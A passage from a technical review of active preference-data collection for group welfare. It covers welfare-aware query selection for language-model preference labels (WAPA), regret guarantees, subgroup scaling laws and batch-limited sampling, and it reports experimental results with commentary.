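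Their algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can improve this rate by more than logarithmic factors. It gives less weight to answers in areas where its estimates are still uncertain, because biased answers could do the most damage there. Treating all answers as unbiased can lead to regret of order ω√K. With a million rounds and ω = 100, that is 100,000, whereas the new bound is about 600 with four sources and 200 with 100 sources. Adding more sources would help little, because they don't reduce ω.

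This model has no welfare function and doesn't suit groups with different tastes. If the newcomers' preference probabilities differed from the supposed ideal by 10 percentage points in every round, ω would be 100,000, and the algorithm would treat their tastes as errors. The result is more useful within a group, for example when several annotators judge on behalf of newcomers and make occasional mistakes. Shi and colleagues give only theoretical results.

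### Voting when people influence each other

People who vote in front of others may not report their own preferences. Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, model a public vote as reflecting a weighted mix of the voter's utility and other people's. Private votes reveal the voter's own preferences but are much harder to obtain. Adachi et al. prove that, unless everyone has the same favourite, no welfare rule of the kind they study can protect the choice from every pattern of influence.

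The welfare rule sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each person's utility ρ times the weight of the one before. At ρ = 1 this is utilitarian welfare, and as ρ approaches 0 it becomes egalitarian. At ρ = 0.5, the weights for three groups are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so step-by-step answers score 0.543 in the city and short answers score 0.443. When ρ is below 1, the sorting requires utility levels that can be compared across people, and these have to come from the model's assumptions about utilities.

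The algorithm chooses the next option and decides whether to pay for private votes:

1. Find the option that could improve welfare the most over the previous one, given the current confidence bounds.
2. Hold a public vote between the two.
3. If the voters' preferences between them are still too uncertain, ask for private votes on the same pair.
4. Use all the votes to update the estimated utilities and the pattern of influence.

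With the setting used in the experiments, one term in the regret bound is of order T^(7/8) over T rounds, and the number of private votes grows roughly as √T. For egalitarian welfare with n voters, the regret bound is up to √n times as large. These guarantees are useful mainly for very long runs. For linear utilities, the bound on private votes is √T · (log T)³. Ignoring constants, this is about 2.6 million at one million rounds, which is more than the one million votes required to ask for a private vote every round.

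The experiments are more encouraging. Adachi and colleagues tested the method on ten synthetic and real-world tasks, including choosing a shared room temperature and negotiating a trip. In the real-world tasks, it had lower regret than a version that treated all voters as one person and a version that ignored the link between public and private votes. It also used fewer private votes than either. Regret is calculated as if the group had adopted every proposed option. That makes sense when people have to sit in a room at each proposed temperature, but voting on a trip that nobody takes uses up little more than the voters' time.

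## What happened when welfare-weighted querying was tested on language-model data?

Most of the experiments so far used bandits, classifiers or a few fixed options. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding and colleagues report the most direct test on language-model data. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), prepares comparisons for training a language model. An AI model first predicts how each person would answer every comparison. The developer can then buy a limited number of human answers, and WAPA chooses which predictions to replace with them.

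The choice matters because AI predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *SocioBench* (2025), language models predicted individual survey answers correctly 30–40% of the time, and they generally did worse for African respondents than for Europeans or North Americans. In *SimBench* (2025), accuracy fell when models simulated particular demographic groups, and it fell most for groups defined by how religious their members are.

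Each party in this setting is a persona, meaning one person described by a written profile. The trained model reads the profile before it responds, so it can give different personas different responses. This makes the setting easier in one respect than the city's, where one policy must serve everybody. WAPA chooses all its queries in one batch, before receiving any answers. The earlier survey method from Ding and colleagues, *Whom to Query for What*, instead picks new respondents after each round. WAPA is active only in the sense that model predictions guide its choice of whom to ask.

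### Welfare as label accuracy

Suppose each persona faces M comparisons. Let p_ij be the base model's predicted chance that persona i prefers the first response in comparison j, and let Y_ij be 1 if the persona does prefer it and 0 otherwise. Once humans have answered the comparisons in a set S, the persona's utility is

U_i(S) = 1 − (1/M) · Σ E[(p_ij − Y_ij)²], summed over the comparisons outside S

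The squared error is called the Brier loss. If the model gives a 90% probability to the response that a persona prefers, the loss is 0.01, and if it gives 90% to the other response, the loss is 0.81. A human answer has a loss of 0. Predicting 50% every time gives a utility of 0.75 without any human answers, so a utility of 0.77 is barely better than guessing.

This scale has a fixed zero and unit, unlike rewards estimated from comparisons. But a wrong label counts the same whether the persona cares a lot or a little. The scale also counts noise as error. If a persona is indifferent and the model correctly predicts 50%, a single human answer is random, yet recording it removes a loss of 0.25.

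The welfare of a set of labels is

J(S) = Σ_i w_i · (U_i(S) + ε)^ρ / ρ, for ρ ≤ 1 and ρ ≠ 0

with a logarithm in place of the power at ρ = 0. For equal weights, this ranks allocations exactly as the isoelastic formula with α = ρ would, applied to utilities shifted up by ε. A lower ρ gives more priority to personas whose labels are inaccurate. The developer can also name a target group, whose members get γ times the weight of everyone else. Ding and colleagues mainly compare two settings. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1, the method maximizes average utility, and with γ = 2 and ρ = −5, it favours both the target group and badly predicted personas.

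### Choosing which predictions to replace

The developer doesn't know in advance which predictions are wrong. WAPA therefore asks several larger AI models, called reference models, to predict the same answers. If p is the base model's prediction and q the average of the reference predictions, the estimated loss that a human answer would remove is

s = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures disagreement between the base model and the reference models, and the second measures how uncertain the reference models are about the answer. If the base model predicts 90% and the reference models average 30%, s is 0.57. If they all predict 90%, it is 0.09. A rule based only on the base model's uncertainty would give both comparisons the same low priority.

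WAPA then repeats two steps until the budget runs out:

1. Choose the comparison whose answer would raise estimated welfare the most.
2. Raise that persona's estimated utility by s/M.

To first order, the welfare gain in step 1 is

(s / M) × w_i × (Û_i + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where Û_i is the persona's current estimated utility. The last two factors play the same role as the welfare sensitivity derived earlier, though for label accuracy instead of the value of a policy. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, a gain for a persona at 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as an equal gain for one at 0.90. Without the shift ε it would count 2.5 times as much. Membership of the target group doubles the weight, so it outweighs even this difference in accuracy. Ding and colleagues use the exact gain, but the approximation picked at least 99.98% of the same comparisons.

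### What the greedy rule optimizes

Ding and colleagues prove that choosing the best next query at each step gives the highest estimated welfare of any set of the same size, though in other problems this approach often leads to a poor overall result. Each query changes only one persona's estimated utility, by an amount fixed in advance. For any one persona, it is best to start with the comparison that has the largest s. Each further query to that persona then adds less welfare, because the remaining values of s are no larger and the persona's utility has risen. Every persona therefore has a list of gains in descending order. Taking the largest available gain at each step collects the B largest gains across all the lists, where B is the budget, and no other set of B queries can have a larger total gain.

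The proof holds even if the reference models are wrong, because it concerns only the welfare they imply. Suppose all the models predict 90% for comparisons where the true chance is 30%. The estimated loss would be 0.09, but the actual expected loss would be 0.57, so WAPA would treat a badly represented persona as well served and rarely ask about it. Such shared errors are plausible. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compares AI simulations with human answers and reports that models often produce very similar outputs for demographic groups whose real members differ a lot.

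Even perfect estimates would not bound welfare regret, because the final policy can serve people badly even when the labels are accurate. Ding and colleagues bound the trained model's prediction error on new personas and prompts. One term in their bound is √((1/N + 1/M) · log(2/δ)), where N is the number of personas and M is the number of prompts. For 77 personas and 612 prompts, the size of one of their datasets, this term is about 0.23 at δ = 0.05. Predicting 50% every time has an error of 0.25, so the bound is uninformative at this scale. It also depends on average utility and gives no separate guarantee for badly served personas.

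Two other results concern the welfare settings. First, maximizing average utility can leave a group below a required minimum that the budget could have met, but when ρ = 1, some choice of group weights will meet any achievable set of minimums. The proof doesn't help a developer who can adjust only γ, since a single target weight may not be enough. Second, a sufficiently negative ρ leads to the allocation that is best for the worst-off persona, whatever the weights, if only one such allocation exists. With 612 comparisons per persona, the proof requires ρ to be below roughly −3,000, so −5 is a mild setting.

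### Data and alternatives

The main dataset, Roleplay, comes from *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote the personas, questions and responses, and also chose the response that each persona would prefer. When a profile was too vague to determine a choice, as the first profiles often were, a model picked a response at random and added a detail to the profile to justify the pick. This cut the entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The "human" answers that WAPA requests on Roleplay are therefore also AI choices, and the profile largely determines them.

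That favours WAPA, because the reference models are given the same profiles. They matched about 82% of the dataset's labels for the African personas, compared with 78% for the base model. But real people have tastes that no profile mentions. There is some evidence that training on this kind of data carries over to them. Singh and colleagues trained a model on Roleplay and gave it a few choices from each of 50 participants, who then preferred its responses to those of an unpersonalized model 68% of the time. However, the study did not test whether reference models can find the labels that are wrong for real people.

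Ding and colleagues focused on four Roleplay collections, with personas from Africa, Asia, North America and Europe. The African collection had 77 personas with 612 comparisons each, or 47,124 in total. The budget covered 20% of these comparisons, or 9,424 answers, an average of about 122 per persona. The base model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the three reference models were larger. The target group was a random tenth of the personas.

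The researchers also used OpinionQA, which contains real answers to Pew Research surveys. Their sample included 3,130 people from four US regions, with 30 questions each and three to five options per question. They used these data to test the choice of labels but did not train a model on them.

The simplest alternative to WAPA picks comparisons at random, so on average it asks about every persona equally often, as uniform collection does. "Entropy" picks the comparisons where the base model is most uncertain, and "reference disagreement" picks those where the reference models differ most from one another. Both use the same welfare weights as WAPA. BAL-PM, a method for active preference learning, combines disagreement between models with a preference for varied prompts and does not account for welfare. An oracle has access to all the true answers and chooses the best possible set of comparisons.

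### Accuracy of the labels

The table shows utility as a percentage for the African personas, measured with the dataset's own labels. The lowest tenth are the personas with the lowest utility under each method.

| Method | γ, ρ | Mean | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | – | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | – | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| BAL-PM | – | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
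| Entropy | 2, −5 | 86.8 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| Reference disagreement | 2, −5 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| WAPA | 1, 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA | 2, −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Oracle | 2, −5 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

In all four collections, WAPA beat the best alternative by about 3 points on the mean, 3 to 5 points for the lowest tenth and 2 to 4 points for the target group. It also led at every budget from 1% to 40%. WAPA still fell far short of the oracle. For the African personas, it achieved only 56% of the oracle's improvement in the mean. No real method could fully match the oracle, because the oracle has access even to answers that nobody could predict.

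The target weight had a strong effect on the labels. Raising γ from 1 to 2 at ρ = 1 increased the target group's utility by 9 to 10 points but lowered both mean utility and the utility of the lowest tenth. More than a third of the queries then went to about a tenth of the personas. In the African collection, that meant about 450 questions for each of the seven target personas, which would be a heavy burden for a real person.

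Lowering ρ to −5 had a much smaller effect. With γ = 1, it raised the lowest tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, partly because badly predicted personas have more large errors to fix and so receive queries even when the objective is the plain average. The gap between the lowest tenth and the mean is then only about 3 points, at which ρ = −5 gives the lowest tenth just 13% more weight. A low ρ is more useful when γ = 2, because it limits how many queries go to the target group. It raised the lowest tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points compared with γ = 2 and ρ = 1.

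Targeting the tenth of personas with the lowest initial estimated utility did not protect the final lowest tenth either. In Ding and colleagues' test, γ = 2 and ρ = −5 raised the targeted group by more than 3 points but lowered the final lowest tenth by 0.2 to 0.6. Once the targeted personas had improved, other personas made up the lowest tenth.

The shift ε also changes whom the method favours. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lifted the target group in the African collection from 93.8 to 95.0 and lowered the lowest tenth from 87.3 to 87.0. A larger shift reduces the effect of differences in utility, so the target weight has more influence.

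### Real survey answers

On OpinionQA, WAPA's mean utility was again about 3 points above the best alternative. With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, however, reference disagreement served the target group in the South better, at 66.5 compared with 65.5. The results for the lowest tenth are more revealing:

| Region | WAPA, γ = 1, ρ = 1 | WAPA, γ = 2, ρ = −5 | Oracle, γ = 1, ρ = 1 | Oracle, γ = 2, ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
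| Midwest | 39.8 | 40.6 | 44.2 | 59.8 |
| Northeast | 40.8 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 61.3 |
| South | 38.9 | 39.8 | 42.5 | 59.0 |
| West | 38.9 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 61.1 |

Changing the welfare settings raised the oracle's score for the lowest tenth by 16 to 18 points and left the mean unchanged. The base model was confidently wrong so often that the oracle could choose whose errors to fix without fixing fewer of them. The same change raised WAPA's score for the lowest tenth by only 1 to 3 points. Welfare weights can therefore matter a lot when the learner knows who is badly represented, but the reference models gave only a weak indication of this.

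The low scores also show that the AI labels were overconfident, and correcting this would have helped more than choosing questions well. The base model's mean utility was 42–44%, while giving every option the same probability would yield at least 60%, even with five options. If the developer had asked 20% of the questions at random and treated all other answers as equally likely, mean utility would have been at least 68%. This is higher than WAPA's 57–60% and even the oracle's 62–64%, both of which keep the base model's predictions for the remaining questions.

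Better AI labels also reduce WAPA's advantage on Roleplay. With no human answers, replacing the base model's predictions with the reference average raised mean utility for the African personas from 81.9 to 85.3, almost as much as collecting a random 20% of the human answers. WAPA's lead over random selection shrank from 4.9 to 1.6 points when the reference average filled in the unqueried labels. With these labels, reference disagreement did slightly better for the lowest tenth in three of the four collections when γ and ρ were both 1.

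Most of WAPA's benefit on Roleplay came from finding comparisons where the larger models' predictions contradicted the small model's. Dropping the uncertainty term and using only this disagreement changed the mean by at most 0.07 points. One reference model worked nearly as well as three, losing 0.1 to 1.6 points. The developer pays for the reference predictions as well as the human answers, and the predictions for Roleplay took about 510 million tokens.

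### After training

Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the completed Roleplay labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour preferred responses without fitting a separate reward model. All the training sets contained the same comparisons and differed only in which labels were human. They tested how well each model predicted preferences on new comparisons, both for the personas in the training data and for new ones.

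With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the gap in mean utility between training only on AI labels and training only on the dataset's labels. BAL-PM recovered 50–59% and entropy 40–49%. For the lowest tenth, WAPA recovered 72–105%, so in one case it did slightly better than full labelling.

The gaps behind these percentages are small, at 1.4 to 1.9 points, and the percentages depend on the model. The next table gives results for the African personas in the training data, including results for a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the trained model favours the response the persona prefers.

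| Training labels | Qwen utility | Qwen accuracy | Llama utility | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 83.4 | 75.2% | 80.0 | 69.1% |
| 20% human, random | 84.1 | 76.2% | 81.5 | 72.2% |
| 20% human, WAPA | 84.8 | 77.6% | 81.8 | 74.8% |
| All from the dataset | 85.0 | 77.8% | 86.1 | 79.7% |

On Llama, WAPA recovered only 28–33% of the gap in mean utility, because full labelling helped this model much more. Random selection achieved about half of WAPA's utility gain on Qwen and about 80% on Llama. WAPA's lead over random selection also shrank sharply after training, from 4.7 points in the labels to 0.7 points on Qwen. Label accuracy treats every queried answer as perfect, whereas a trained model has to apply what it learned to new comparisons.

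Changing the welfare settings γ and ρ made almost no difference to the trained models. Ding and colleagues varied both for the North American and African collections. Across four settings, each measure for personas in the training data moved by at most 0.13 points, while WAPA's lead over random selection and entropy was at least 0.37 points. Doubling the target group's weight at ρ = 1 lowered that group's utility by 0.1 points in both collections. They report no repeated training runs, so these small differences could be due to chance. Most of the gain evidently came from finding wrong labels, regardless of whose they were.

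The target group was chosen at random, which may explain part of this result. Its members share no particular taste, so extra answers from them add little that the model couldn't learn from other personas. A group like the city's newcomers, with shared preferences that the AI labels get wrong, might benefit more from a higher weight, but nobody has yet tested this with WAPA.

Smoothing the remaining AI labels after collection helped badly served personas more than changing the welfare settings did. Ding and colleagues averaged each prediction with those for similar personas, which reduced the error in the unqueried labels by 11–12%. After retraining, the mean changed by less than 0.1 points, but the lowest tenth gained 0.25 to 0.58 points.

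### Human rankings of the responses

Predicting a person's preference is different from writing a response that suits them. In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked responses from four trained models without knowing which model wrote each one. They gave 128 rankings for 96 combinations of persona and prompt.

| Training labels | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% human, random | 2.75 | 14.7% |
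| 20% human, entropy | 2.65 | 20.1% |
| 20% human, WAPA | 2.30 | 27.3% |
| All from the dataset | 2.31 | 37.9% |

WAPA did better than random selection and entropy, and its average rank matched that of full labelling. But the evidence is weak, because the raters judged what would suit a fictional persona, not what they liked themselves, and 76 of the 96 cases had only one rater. Where several people ranked the same responses, they agreed on 48% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers also chose some cases partly because the responses differed. When DeepSeek judged the same 96 cases, random selection came first, though DeepSeek often changed its ranking when the responses appeared in a different order.

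The raters saw only models trained with γ = 1 and ρ = 1. The evaluation therefore compares ways of finding useful labels and does not test the effect of giving some people more weight.

### A few answers for badly predicted countries

Directing human answers to poorly predicted groups had a larger effect in a test on real survey data. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used a language model to predict the most common answer in each of 13 countries. Their method searches for a set of answers that are mutually consistent according to the model, then uses them as examples for predicting new ones. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, they set the answer to the model's least confident question to its true value and ran the search again. They did this once in each of four test rounds, so they used only four true answers for each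 of these countries.

| How they chose the question | Nigeria | Indonesia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident answer | 70% | 61% | 76% |
| Standard active learning | 37% | 54% | 72% |
| Random | 42% | 54% | 61% |

Accuracy was measured on questions outside the search. For Nigeria, choosing the least confident answer beat random choice by 28 points. This is probably because the search can settle on very different sets of answers and a well-placed correction steers it to a better one. One true answer per round seems unlikely to carry enough information about a country to explain the gain. Mahbub and colleagues used a single random seed for these runs, so they could not show how often corrections have this effect. The other ten countries showed no statistically significant change.

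## How much is gained over uniform collection?

In the language-model experiments, choosing queries well raised accuracy by about 1 to 28 points over random choice. The proved guarantees help explain when the gain is large and when uniform collection is good enough.

The table compares these guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms. M is the number of groups, N the number of answers or rounds, K the number of policies or responses, d the complexity of the model and ε the allowed error. Δ is the gap that determines how often the learner must query a policy-group pair. One row comes from *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023), in which the learner chooses which examples to label within each group.

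| Method | Learner chooses | Objective | Answers | Active | Uniform or passive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aznag and colleagues | Group | Percentage by which variance exceeds the best possible | Measurements | √(M/N) for the worst group, M/N for the total | Constant | Factor of at most M |
| Carpentier and Munos | Group | Variance of a weighted average | Measurements | Best variance + M^(1/3)/N^(4/3) | Up to M times the best variance | Factor of at most M |
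| Shekhar and colleagues | Group | Worst-group error above the best achievable | Labels | √(d/N) | Constant, unless equal shares are right | Exponent, if the classifier pools all data equally |
| Abernethy and colleagues | Group | Worst-group loss | Labels | 1/√N, plus error from the comparison sets | 1/√N on existing training data | None shown |
| Zhang, Zhan and colleagues | Group | Worst-group error within ε | Labels | (d + M)/ε² answers | dM/ε² answers | Factor below the smaller of d and M |
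| Rittler and Chaudhuri | Examples in each group | Worst-group error within ε | Labels | dM + M/ε² answers, with little noise | (d + M)/ε² answers, choosing only the group | Exponent of 1/ε in the term with d, on favourable instances |
| Wang and Scarlett, elimination | Policy and group | Finding the best egalitarian policy | Scores | Sum of 1/Δ² over all policy-group pairs | KM divided by the smallest Δ² | Favourable instances only |
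| Wang and Scarlett, StableOpt | Policy and group | Egalitarian welfare regret | Scores | √(KM/N) | √(KM/N) | None in the worst case |
| Liu, Shi and Sun | Question and annotator | Regret under one shared reward | Comparisons | 1/√N | 1/√N | Factor |
| Brodkey and colleagues | Pair | Margin by which a group prefers the best fixed policy | Comparisons | √(K/N) | √(K²/N) | Factor of K/2 in the number of answers |
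| Ahmed and Ghasemi | Pair | Cumulative Nash regret | Comparisons by every group | N^(2/3) | N, if random pairs never stop | Exponent |
| Ding and colleagues | Person and prompt | Estimated welfare of the labels | Comparisons | No rate | No rate | Known only from experiments |

Rates for different objectives cannot be ranked against each other. Ahmed and Ghasemi's N^(2/3) is a total loss, which grows with every round, while Shekhar and colleagues' √(d/N) is the error of a final classifier, which shrinks as N grows. In Aznag and colleagues' result, "constant" means that uniform collection always needs the same percentage of extra samples, whereas in Shekhar and colleagues' result it means an error that no amount of data removes.

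Some gains in the exponent disappear if the learner makes better use of uniformly collected data. Shekhar and colleagues' classifier weights every example equally, so collecting equal shares from each group can leave it permanently with the wrong compromise between groups. A learner that gave the harder group's examples more weight could avoid this and would then lose only a factor, with the same exponent. In Ahmed and Ghasemi's setting, a learner could compare random pairs for a while and then commit to the policy that looks best. If the preference gaps are fixed, its regret is also of order N^(2/3), but larger than the bound for their algorithms by a factor of about (K/F)^(1/3), where K is the number of options and F is the number of different favourites. With ten options and three favourites, that factor is 1.5.

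No row covers the city's exact problem, which is to choose both the group and the pair so that one shared policy has low final welfare regret. In the worst case, choosing them actively can reduce regret only by a factor, and can't make it shrink faster than 1/√N as the number of answers N grows. This is because two policies whose welfare differs by about 1/√N are hard to tell apart after N noisy answers, whoever gives them. Zhong and colleagues already achieve the 1/√N rate with existing data that cover the best policy well.

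### When equal shares are nearly best

To estimate a policy's welfare, uniform collection needs 1 + c² times as many answers as the best allocation, where c is the standard deviation of w_g σ_g (a group's sensitivity times its noise) across groups, divided by its mean. That is 4% more answers when c is 0.2 and 25% more when c is 0.5. Groups therefore have to differ a lot in noise or sensitivity before unequal shares save much.

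Uniform collection also does well on the hardest instances. Suppose policy A gives every group a value of 0.6, while B and C each give two groups 0.6 and the third 0.5. The learner doesn't know which group is dissatisfied, so it has to measure all nine policy-group pairs precisely enough to detect a gap of 0.1, which equal allocation does. Wang and Scarlett point out that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

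Rejecting a policy takes few queries when it serves many groups badly. If 25 of 50 groups are clearly dissatisfied, five groups picked at random include at least one of them 97% of the time, so a few answers from each would usually be enough to reject the policy. Wang and Scarlett note that their elimination algorithm misses this saving because it starts by querying every group.

A small budget may not be enough to learn the best allocation. For normally distributed data from three groups with noise levels of 1, 1 and 2, the leading term of Variance-UCB's guarantee for the worst-estimated group beats uniform collection after about 160 samples. For the total variance, the leading term beats uniform collection only after about 9,400 samples, because uniform collection is already close to the best. The algorithm may beat uniform collection sooner, since the guarantees are upper bounds on its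 error.

A large budget can also remove the advantage of adaptive sampling. On the Adult income data, Shekhar and colleagues found that adaptive sampling did much better than uniform sampling with small samples, but as the samples grew, every method approached the same limit for white men, the worst-predicted group. Sampling in natural proportions did about as well as adaptive sampling because white men made up 63% of the records. In the UTKFace photographs, the worst-predicted group made up only 14%, and sampling in natural proportions did particularly badly with small samples.

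### Can one group's answers replace another's?

If answers from residents also teach the model what newcomers want, the exact split matters less. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed an early scaling law for this effect in ordinary prediction tasks:

loss of group g ≈ A_g / n_g^p + B_g / n^q + C_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total number from all groups. A_g measures how much the group's loss depends on its own examples, B_g measures how much it depends on the total, and C_g is the loss that remains with unlimited data. An earlier law left out the B_g term.

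A simple linear model shows where the two kinds of dependence come from. Suppose each feature has the same effect in every group, but each group has its own baseline. Data from every group then help to estimate the effects of the features, but only a group's own data help to estimate its baseline.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups. In one task, a model decides whether the animal or vehicle in a photograph moves by air or by land. The fitted B_g was almost zero, so other groups' photographs hardly helped. According to the fit, cutting the animal photographs from 5,000 to 500 out of 10,000 would raise the error on animals from about 7% to 20%. In another task, a model predicts star ratings from book reviews. Cutting the history reviews from 25,000 to 2,500 out of 50,000 would raise the average error on history reviews only from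 0.536 to 0.538 stars. These figures are rough because quite different parameters can fit the same data.

If p is the same for all groups, the query shares that minimize the average loss over the population are proportional to (γ_g A_g)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. Suppose p = 1, A_g is the same for all groups, and the city is 70% residents, 20% business owners and 10% newcomers. The best query shares are then 52%, 28% and 20%, so even a planner who cares only about the average user should sample newcomers at twice their population share. If the objective weights the groups equally, as the city's welfare functions do, the same formula gives equal shares.

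The exact shares have little effect on average loss. In the photograph task, average loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. The losses of individual groups changed much more, so the allocation matters more for egalitarian objectives.

Rolf and colleagues also tested whether they could find the best allocation from a pilot sample. They fitted the law to 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres and used it to choose the shares for a new sample, aiming to minimize the higher of the two genres' losses. On average, the chosen shares made that loss lower than equal or population shares did, without raising the average loss. But the recommended shares were unstable. Across ten pilots, one genre's recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82% for a new sample of 40,000, and from 0.02% to 4% for a new sample of 5,000.

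Data from other groups can make predictions for a group worse, which the law does not account for. In a collection of skin images from several studies, leaving out the largest study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, improved predictions for the other studies. The chance that the model ranked a malignant image above a benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

### Why rebalancing helps some groups and not others

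The scaling law describes how much a group relies on its own data but doesn't explain why. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that this reliance depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. In their main experiments, they trained a model on a random sample and then retrained its last layer on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100%. The tasks included reading chest X-rays, detecting skin lesions and finding toxic comments.

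The effect of a subgroup's share on accuracy varied widely, with slopes from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its last layer had been retrained on their images. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when none of them were used in retraining.

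Three common explanations did not consistently predict which subgroups gained more from a larger share: rarity in the original training data, poor performance by the original model, and unbalanced labels. Sending more queries to the worst-predicted group therefore may not help that group.

Separation between the subgroups predicted the effect better. Alloula and colleagues measured it by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They compared the model's internal representations of examples from two subgroups with the same correct label. If this distance is at most s, and only the last layer changes, they prove that

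change in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2s + change in overall accuracy

If s is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, no reallocation can change either subgroup's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. This is only an upper limit, so a large distance does not guarantee a large effect. But in the experiments distance and effect were correlated, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained the whole model or trained it from scratch.

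They also tested two large radiology models. Balancing the data by imaging procedure or camera view raised average subgroup accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race made little difference. As predicted, the models separated images by procedure and view more than by gender or race. The evidence that this separation causes the effect is weak. Training a model to reduce the separation lowered the distance between subgroups by about 13% and the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00, but the slope was already small.

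Separation means something slightly different for preference data. If newcomers and business owners judge the same pairs, only their answers can differ, so the distance between pairs that received the same answer mostly reflects disagreement between the groups. Residents' answers can largely replace newcomers' answers if that distance is small, but the city needs newcomers' own answers if it is large. Either way, the city has to collect some newcomers' answers before it can measure the distance.

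### How many batches does the learner need?

The rates for active methods are often derived assuming that the learner can adjust after every answer or over hundreds of rounds. A survey panel might return answers in only two or three batches. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) study how limiting the number of rounds affects the number of samples needed in multi-distribution learning.

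They first assume that some predictor makes no errors for any group. As in the standard game for this problem, the learner shifts weight towards the badly predicted groups after each round. After r rounds, it takes a majority vote of its predictors. This takes about (d·M^(2/r) + M)/ε examples, and no method can avoid a factor of about M^(1/r) on d. A refined version needs only three rounds to reduce the number to about (d√M + M)/ε. With d = 100, M = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the totals are:

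| Rounds | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 22,000 |
| About log M | 4,000 |

The proof of the lower bound uses groups that require different numbers of examples. Suppose one of 100 groups requires 1,000 examples, ten require 100 each and 89 require 10 each. The learner doesn't know which is which, and it can't learn anything about one group from another group's examples.

With three batches, it can take 10 examples from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 groups it has not yet learned, and finally 1,000 from the hardest group, for a total of 3,100 examples. With two batches, it could take 100 from every group and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000. With a single batch, it would have to take 1,000 from every group, for a total of 100,000.

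This trade-off does not apply directly to preference answers, because they are noisy. For noisy labels, an algorithm from Haghtalab and colleagues uses the optimal number of examples and takes about √M rounds. The earlier algorithm from Zhang, Zhan and colleagues takes about log(M)/ε² rounds. With 100 groups and ε = 0.05, that is about 10 rounds compared with 1,800. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that their general approach needs at least some power of M rounds, so a method that takes far fewer rounds would have to work differently.

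The city has only three groups, so a few batches should be enough, or perhaps just two if it only needs to learn noise levels. Suppose its measurements are normally distributed, with noise levels of 1, 1 and 2. A pilot of 100 measurements per group estimates each noise level to within about 7%. If the city then divides the remaining 2,700 measurements so that the final shares match these estimates, the total variance is typically less than 1% above the optimum, compared with 12.5% for uniform collection. More batches become useful when the learner has to find a few difficult groups among many.

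Some guarantees weaken when examples are batched. The bound from Abernethy and colleagues depends on the number of model updates, not the number of examples, so with batches of 50 their method needs 50 times as much data for the same guarantee. They note, however, that batches often improve convergence in practice.

### Choosing which examples to label

Rittler and Chaudhuri ask how many labels a learner can save by choosing which examples to label within each group, compared with choosing only which group to sample from. They assume unlabelled examples are plentiful and aim to minimize the worst-group error.

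With a single group, a standard method keeps a set of promising classifiers and collects labels only where they disagree. This is enough to compare any two of them because they make the same errors everywhere else. With several groups, those shared errors can determine which group is worst off.

In an example from Rittler and Chaudhuri, two classifiers disagree on half of each group's examples. On this half, the first is wrong 25% of the time for group 1 and 33% for group 2, while the second is wrong 34% of the time for group 1 and never for group 2. The first therefore has the lower worst-group error on this half, at 33% compared with 34%. On the other half, where the classifiers agree, neither is wrong for group 1 and both are wrong 50% of the time for group 2. Over all examples, the worst-group error is 42% for the first classifier and 25% for the second.

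Their algorithm also labels some examples on which the classifiers agree. This is fairly cheap, because one set of labels measures the error of all the remaining classifiers at once. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, the total number of labels is at most

M · d · θ² · (ν²/ε² + 1) · log²(1/ε) + M · log(1/ε) / ε²

Here ν is the lowest achievable worst-group error. The disagreement coefficient θ is small if, as the learner discards bad classifiers, the remaining ones soon agree on most examples.

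Choosing only the group takes about (d + M)/ε² labels. Choosing examples removes the factor 1/ε² from the term with d when ν is small, but multiplies that term by M, so the advantage fades as groups multiply. If ν is negligible, a sufficient condition for an advantage is

M · log(1/ε) ≤ d < 1 / (θ² · ε² · log²(1/ε))

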